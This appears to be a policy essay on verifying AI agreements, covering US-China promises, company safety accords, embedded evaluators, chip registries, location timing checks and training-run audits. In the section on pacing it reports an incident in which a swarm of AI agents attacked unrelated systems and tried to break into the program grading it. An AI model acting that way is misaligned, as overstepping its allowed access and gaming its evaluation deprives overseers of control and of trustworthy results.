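- Tying hands: a government or company makes a promise in public, so that breaking it would cost it votes or reputation.
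- Sunk costs: it pays at the outset, for instance by building facilities to test AI systems.
- Installment costs: it takes on a cost that recurs for years. One of the CSET examples is keeping accounts of how AI chips in data centres are used.
- Reducible costs: it pays up front but can recover the money over time by behaving as it said it would, as with investment in models whose workings people can understand.

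A compute-reporting scheme can be a useful signal even before anyone fully trusts its figures, because a developer that planned to hide a training run would have to falsify its chip accounts every month, with more staff in on the secret each time.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also discuss Anthropic's decision not to release Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They see this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid starting a race. The delay was probably costly, but a signal works only if its intended audience notices it, and an unreleased product is easy to miss.

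In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up less by waiting, so the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if OpenAI needed the listing to raise money.

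### What Washington and Beijing promised

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that issue.

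Both governments announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical official texts. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Bessent described it as launched by 11 November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

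Each country promised to tell the other about incidents, but neither promised to hold back from anything. If one stays silent, the other cannot know whether nothing happened or nobody reported it. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents count or what notice each side must give. Compute plays no part in the arrangement. The hotline could still be useful alongside a verified agreement, because a state could use it to explain a suspicious event quickly, making a false alarm less likely to end the agreement.

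The second promise came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point he said the promise covered "any military decisions", and at another only the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow an AI system to choose targets in a war that humans had started. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

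Chip inspections could not verify the Shenzhen promise, because the same model on the same few chips can advise an officer or act without one. The difference may be a single software setting, and a rival could check for it only inside the other side's command systems, which are among the last places a state would open to inspectors. Still, the promise may be closer to an assurance game than most AI promises are. A government gains little from letting software start a war that its leaders did not choose, so each side has its own reasons to comply.

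### What the companies promised

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

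Outside evaluators could check some of this, but the accord leaves much open about who they are and whom they answer to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the provision for independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair, because an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reason to be lenient. The signatories, which include the largest designer of AI chips, agreed to an audit of their safety controls but not to a limit on compute or a count of chips.

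Anthropic once made a much more definite promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy also required Anthropic to test a model at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, which means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. But only Anthropic knew the figures. Outsiders generally overestimated its training compute, so they could hardly have checked whether it was testing on time.

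In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is unsurprising, because in both games above a party that holds back while the others race gets the lowest payoff. The promise relied on tied hands, meaning that breaking it would damage Anthropic's reputation, and Anthropic was evidently willing to accept that damage.

### Embedded evaluators and the case for pacing

Anthropic's current position is that AI companies should slow down together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the case in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mostly because AI systems now help to build their successors. The second is what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and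 tried to break into the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are capable enough to study, so even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while giving developers time to make each one safe and outsiders time to confirm it. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows.

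The evaluators bear most directly on whether anyone should believe a company. They would come from an outside body such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and would have lasting access much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the officials whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have since started work there.

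This arrangement deals sensibly with Coe and Vaynman's problem. The evaluators see a great deal, but they work for neither a competitor nor a foreign government, so the company can show them things it would never show a rival. Amodei does not include monitoring compute in their job, but it could easily be added. Evaluators with an employee's access could compare a log of training jobs with what they see staff doing, and staff would find it difficult to hide a large training run from people working beside them.

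In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the comparison with banks is misleading. The law requires bank supervision and backs it with heavy fines. A voluntary evaluator is more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry's own funders match those salaries, the evaluators are not independent. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, as saying that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will.

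The last of these objections is the most serious, because a company that can dismiss its evaluators can set p in the formula to zero whenever cheating becomes attractive. Dismissing them would alarm the public, so they still have some value as a warning. Amodei's proposals partly answer Karpf. In his September essay, he calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In the November one, he makes them one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing. A law could make the evaluators' access permanent, but it would still have to settle who pays.

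Karpf complains more broadly that every part of the plan suits Anthropic and that the company will revise the plan when it gets in the way. Karpf says Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei replies in the November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety's sake, and that good practices spread because job candidates who turn down rival companies tell them why. If that is right, companies gain something by being careful, and their situation is less like a prisoner's dilemma than it looks. But most of the evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and the February decision counts against it.

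Amodei also rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but no outsider can check a promise that depends on what a company believes. Stan reports that Beijing called the industry's slowdown proposal fearmongering. Beijing may have trusted the proposal even less because Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates.

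### Promises between competitors and antitrust law

In the second step of Amodei's plan, competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. A court might be more willing to accept a shared standard for safety tests than a cap on how capable a product may be, but pacing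 requires such a cap.

Verification adds to the legal risk. Members of a cartel that restricts output also face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would profit by secretly producing more, so they often exchange sales figures to catch cheaters. AI companies that swapped logs of their training compute would appear to be doing much the same. An independent auditor could collect the logs and report only whether a company had exceeded the limit. Rivals would then learn much less about one another's business, but the underlying agreement would remain open to legal challenge.

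A statute would avoid most of these problems. If Congress set the limit, each company would be obeying the law instead of keeping a bargain with its rivals, and since *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby for legislation together. The government could also send its own inspectors, whom the companies could not dismiss. But an American statute would not bind developers in China, whose restraint would still depend on an agreement between the two governments.

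## Transparency about where the chips are

If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would first want to know where the other's chips are. The chips' locations reveal little about what the chips are doing, so states should find it easier to share them than to accept most other kinds of inspection.

The parties would have to track new chips as they leave the factory and find the chips that already exist. Tracking new chips is mostly record-keeping at a few factories, but finding existing ones means searching whole countries, possibly against the owners' wishes. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that good tracking makes the search much easier. Once every new chip is recorded, a hidden cluster can't grow, and the parties only have to look for chips acquired before the agreement began.

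### A registry for new chips

A chip registry is a record of each AI chip's identity, owner and location. The manufacturer would enter a chip's serial number when it finished making the chip. Each company that handled the chip afterwards would report receiving it and passing it on, and the final owner would report the building where it is installed. If a seller reported shipping a chip that no buyer reported receiving, inspectors could start by investigating that shipment.

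Koopmanschap and Barten propose a registry that tracks every chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. They would also refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and halt production at any factory the parties cannot track. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, because few factories make the chips and nobody could build an advanced factory in secret. The registry would still work if the parties lowered their compute threshold, since it tracks individual chips rather than clusters above a certain size.

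The analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty. It also does not cover what may be the hardest part, how the United States and China would check each other's record-keeping. A Chinese list of Chinese-made chips would be of little use to Washington without inspectors at the factories, and Beijing would want the same access to the factories that supply American companies.

Chips become much harder to follow once they are on the market. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, and some through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Following every chip through the paperwork would not be feasible, so the paper suggests tracing a random sample, though sellers can still forge documents.

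The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of how many chips exporters have shipped over time, but these do not show what chips are in a given building now. One group of pre-approved foreign data centres already has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend these requirements to others and set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. To cover chips resold between foreign countries, BIS would need help from foreign governments, some of which would probably refuse.

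### Accounting for the chips that already exist

For chips made before a registry existed, the parties would have to work backwards from production:

Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that manufacturers have made 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. If every chip in an identified building also has a known owner, the accounts look like this:

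| Chips | Millions |
| --- | --- |
| In an identified building | 3.0 |
| Owner known, building not identified | 12.7 |
| Attributed to China, but not to a particular company | 1.1 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 |
| Total made | 20.2 |

Epoch AI relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large sites. A government could instead order the companies on its territory to report where their chips are, and their reports should account for most of the 12.7 million.

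That leaves the 4.5 million chips in the next two rows. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, so that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. This number is an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a very loose one. A million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so the accounts alone cannot yet rule out the training run in the earlier examples.

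The bound also depends on the known owners being honest. A government planning to cheat could have one of its own companies declare fewer chips than it owns, and the undeclared chips would come from the 15.7 million that look safely traced. The parties would therefore have to check declarations as well as look for missing chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for chips destroyed, but Avellar and Grunewald cite a study that allows a rough estimate. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware faults. If the same rate held for all 20.2 million chips, owners would remove about 90,000 a year, almost enough for a cluster of 100,000. The rate comes from only about five replacements a year at one site, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the estimate suggests that the parties should not count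 a chip as destroyed until an inspector has seen it.

A hidden stock of old chips becomes more useful to a cheater each year, because algorithms improve faster than the chips fail.

### Checking a chip's location by timing its reply

A registry entry gives the place where the owner says a chip is. A verifier can test the claim remotely by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number as a challenge. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
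2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against its records, which confirms that the reply came from the right chip. This cryptographic proof of identity is called attestation.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

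If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 km of the sender. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A verifier is safer using the larger figure, because no signal can travel faster than light.

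If the landmark is in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not on the mainland. The same reply time to a landmark in Bangkok would not rule out the mainland, because southern China is only about 800 km away. The verifier would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

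A slow reply is harder to interpret because busy networks and indirect cables add delay, which usually makes a chip look farther away than it is, even when its owner is honest. The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it has moved, so a verifier who gets a slow reply has to follow it up in some other way.

Georgetown's CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell which country a chip is in, unless it is near a border, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city. The method also does not show who is using the chip, and that user could be renting it from abroad.

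Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, far less than the chips cost. But a chip can respond only when installed and connected, so the method does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also fails if a cheater takes over a landmark or copies a chip's secret key.

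Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to avoid relying on keys, which someone with physical access to a chip and advanced laboratory equipment might extract. Their method identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip, and the server can change the conditions of the race each time so that old answers can't be reused. The manufacturer would record a set of these fingerprints before selling the chip, and the verifier would later have the chip reproduce one of them.

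Tee and Happel tested this in 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips that they rented online. They used 80% of the runs as the reference set and tried to match the rest to the right chip. They identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs.

These are good results for a first test, but a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips. Tee and Happel acknowledge they have not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport or at different temperatures, or that an attacker could not imitate it.

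Another problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey, and the verifier has to subtract that time precisely. If a cheater ran the program 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would let the chip be 2,900 km farther away by fibre with no change in the total time. The method will probably need a much quicker fingerprint before it can support tight limits on distance.

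Nvidia has a commercial tool for checking where chips are, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse, and that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Many chips already in use, including the H100, would need some other check.

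### Inspecting declared sites

An inspector who visits a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with the registry, check that the machines work, and photograph what is there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking a random sample, because a large site has too many chips to examine one by one.

A fairly small sample is enough. If a fraction f of an owner's registered chips is missing and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

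1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose an owner with 100,000 registered chips has moved 2,800 of them to a secret site. Then f is 2.8%, and the inspector has an even chance of noticing after checking 25 chips and a 95% chance after checking 106. If the owner had a million chips and moved the same number, the inspector would need to check about 1,070 for a 95% chance, which is still manageable.

Inspectors can also ask for the chips instead of travelling to them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres routinely replace faulty chips, so the extra work would be small.

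An advantage of this method in an agreement between rival states is that inspectors don't enter the data centre. A chip's main memory also empties when it loses power, so a chip given to inspectors should reveal little about the owner's work. The owner might still worry about what the inspectors did to the chip before returning it.

Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage in real time. Auditors can make faking harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. They can also install fixed cameras in tamper-evident cases, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to monitor nuclear material.

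Even an in-person inspection can fail to reveal that chips are missing. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they schemed to smuggle chips to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers.

Each of these checks begins with a list of declared or sold chips, and such a list can leave out a lot, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. In the 1980s the agency concentrated on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. It later began to combine inspections with a much wider range of information about each state.

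### Ten methods compared

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that the US government could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They count a method as established if someone already uses it for export controls or another kind of verification. They rate its effectiveness as high if even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find it difficult to evade, medium if a sophisticated buyer has ways around it, and low if a moderately well-funded buyer could defeat it alone.

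| Method | What it involves | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | Tracing chips through invoices and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visiting the site and checking the chips | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watching the site through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
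| Directed video walkthrough | Telling staff with a camera where to go | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Asking for particular chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Timing a chip's reply | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Customer checks | Investigating who owns and controls the buyer | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
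| Audits of customer checks | Reviewing whether exporters investigated properly | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the buyer's stated use with its business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Cloud compute audits | Adding up the compute sold to each cloud customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

On-site inspection is the only method in the table that is both established and highly effective, but it is also the most intrusive. Delay-based checks are the only method rated highly effective and not at all invasive. That rating looks generous, because Avellar and Grunewald explain that a capable adversary could evade the method, which makes its effectiveness medium by their own definition. They say the ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

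The ratings might also be lower for a treaty. BIS mostly checks companies, and it can often rely on the government of the country where they operate. Under a treaty, the suspect could be the government itself, which controls the border, the company registry and much of the telephone network. But a state that wanted the treaty to last could give inspectors much better access than an exporter's customers do now.

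Avellar and Grunewald would use the methods in layers. Delay-based checks would run continuously, video inspections would back them up, and inspectors would visit only where the risk was high or something looked wrong. This makes sense for an agency as short of money as BIS. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that amount would not be enough.

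### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

To find undeclared compute, the parties have to start by looking at buildings from the outside. Satellites are the obvious tool because using them requires no permission from the state being observed. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment is the best clue, since a data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat.

A 10 MW cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Smaller clusters look more and more like ordinary businesses:

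| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Other sites with a similar power supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

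The main test of satellite detection used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to establish where detection stops working. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the results also do not show how well detection works between 3.2 MW and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their limit of 10,000 H100s depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

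A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot when inspectors search a whole country. If a program examined 50,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 500 sites to rule out.

Electricity records can shorten a list of possible data centres identified from overhead images. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand, but few of them look like data centres from above, so a building that matches in both power use and appearance is worth visiting. However, utilities hold the records, so inspectors would need a rival state's cooperation to get them there.

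Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm suspicions about a site, even an underground one, but only if inspectors can place them nearby, so they are not much use for searching an entire country.

Whistleblowers may reveal secret data centres that instruments miss. Builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers all learn something about such a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten recommend programmes that encourage them to report it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of coming forward in a given year, a secret shared by 100 people has a 63% chance of getting out that year, but one shared by ten people has only a 10% chance. The 1% is invented, and the real figure may be lower because a state would choose its staff for loyalty. But whistleblowing, like satellite detection, becomes less reliable as sites get smaller, because fewer people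 know about them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them. If a state was hiding sites, inspectors could not confidently rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Whether this is good enough depends on the agreement. 10,000 H100s need nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives investigators plenty of time. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, then a year later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks. With newer chips that do twice as much work for the same power, a 10 MW site could do it in less than four weeks. After two years, 2,800 H100s might be enough, and they would draw about 3 MW, slightly less than the largest site Clymer's program missed.

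One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest clusters that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could not enforce such a rule by searching for buildings, so they would have to rely almost entirely on the registry, honest declarations and whistleblowers.

### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced attempt to make location checks compulsory is an American bill, the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The bill is meant to catch smuggling to China, but verifying an agreement with China would use much the same technology.

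People have disagreed from the start about whether that technology is ready. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that it was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously that month.

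In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed with their industry association about whether chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster's summary of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Foster cosponsors the bill. But Nvidia decided later that month to require its own location tool for some customers, which makes it hard to call tracking infeasible, at least for newer chips. It is fairer to call it untested, because no outsider has checked Nvidia's figures and the published experiments are small.

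Some people who favour tracking think the bill does too little. Newsroom America reports that the draft would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. These differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement about its own chips is only an assurance. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Tee and Happel's warning about stolen keys applies to any version that relies on signals from the chip. Avellar and Grunewald stress that detecting a violation achieves little unless someone investigates it.

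On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act's backers needed, agreed to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department could still choose the method. By 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

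The Act would cover chips that leave the United States, but not the very large number that stay. China is unlikely to see that as mutual transparency, and it already distrusts American tracking. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues", citing claims that its chips could be located and shut down remotely. A treaty would probably need landmarks run jointly by the two countries or by a neutral body, and the United States would have to let those landmarks time the replies of chips in its own data centres.

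## Transparency about what the chips are doing

A rival can learn from a registry that a state has 100,000 H100s in a certain building, but not whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, a verifier needs evidence about the computations the chips run, and the owner will want to supply it without handing over the model's weights, code or data.

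Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the work an owner declares happened as described and complied with the rules, and that this work accounts for everything the known chips did. Several methods do well at one task and badly at the other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026 by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that states might want to check: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model running on them has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data.

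Many of the methods use a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and produce the file only if challenged. If the developer has altered the file in the meantime, its hash won't match the one handed over earlier.

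### Shavit's protocol

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to check training runs in this way, and much of the later research builds on the scheme. It has five steps:

1. Every AI chip runs firmware (low-level software that the chipmaker has signed) which freezes the chip briefly at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights then in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware stores a hash of it where the owner cannot change it, or sends the hash to a server the verifier trusts.
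2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from the registry. An inspector checks each one's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site.
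4. For each hash found on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. The two sides test it on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both accept and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster re-runs a few segments of the training.
5. Programs on the trusted cluster compare the transcript with the agreement, for instance by adding up the training compute or testing the finished model. Only the results leave the cluster.

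The copies have to come at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand.

To re-run a segment, the trusted cluster starts from a checkpoint W_i, trains for k steps on the recorded data, and compares its result W′_(i+k) with the next checkpoint in the transcript. It accepts the segment if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

which means that the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance ε. Some tolerance is necessary because tiny hardware differences make even two identical training runs drift apart. Re-running only segments keeps the cost down, since repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original.

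A developer that had trained a forbidden model would then have hashes on its chips that only an incriminating transcript could explain. It could refuse to hand one over, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

### How many chips to check

The formula for finding missing chips also works for misused ones. If the misused fraction is f and the verifier checks s chips, the chance of picking at least one is

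1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose an owner with a million H100s puts 10,000 of them on a secret run, so that f is 1%. A hundred checks would find at least one of those chips 63% of the time, and 300 would do so 95% of the time.

Shavit's full formula accounts for misused chips that haven't saved a copy recently. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it saved at least one in a month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. This lowers the effective f to 0.95%, and 300 checks then succeed 94% of the time.

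Hashes from early in a run can't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before that point. Shavit therefore either promises to catch only runs that reach twice the threshold or sets the threshold for investigation at half the legal limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would start investigating at 5 × 10^25. The 10,000 chips in the example need nine and a half months for the whole run, which leaves time for four monthly rounds of checks in the second half. The developer's chance of evading detection in all four is about one in 100,000.

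Checking chips worldwide would take more people. Shavit estimated that finding any training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, would take 232,000 checks a year if there were ten million chips. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of chips, so the 20.2 million chips counted by Epoch AI would require about 470. Smaller runs also take more inspectors to catch. If algorithms became six times more efficient in a year, an equally capable model could be trained with a sixth of the computing power, and catching that run among 20.2 million chips would take nearly 3,000 inspectors.

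### What the protocol takes for granted

The calculation's most important assumption is that the verifier has a complete list of the owner's chips, since a random sample cannot include an unlisted chip.

It also assumes that nobody can alter the hashes. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage afterwards. But a chipmaker working with its own government could build a weakness into the firmware, which would leave no damage for inspectors to find.

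Another assumption is that forging a transcript is impractical, which nobody has proved. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a way for developers to show that they trained a model themselves, and researchers have found ways to defeat the original method. A state hiding a forbidden model would be an even harder opponent, because it could base its forgery on the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

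One countermeasure Shavit suggests is to make developers start every run from random weights generated by a known formula, so that they could not report one long run as several short ones. Another is to have them submit hashes of their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. Submitting hashes in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. This limitation is more serious now than it was in 2023, because much of the recent improvement in models has come from reinforcement learning.

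The firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, Shavit proposes exempting some chips from the scheme, so the verifier could verify only the rest.

### Re-running a model's answers

A verifier can also re-run inference, which would help to check a promise to use only a model that had passed certain tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider declares how it produces answers: the model and its weights, the number format, the settings that control how the model chooses words, and the random-number seed. The verifier then repeats the calculation for a batch of recorded questions and answers.

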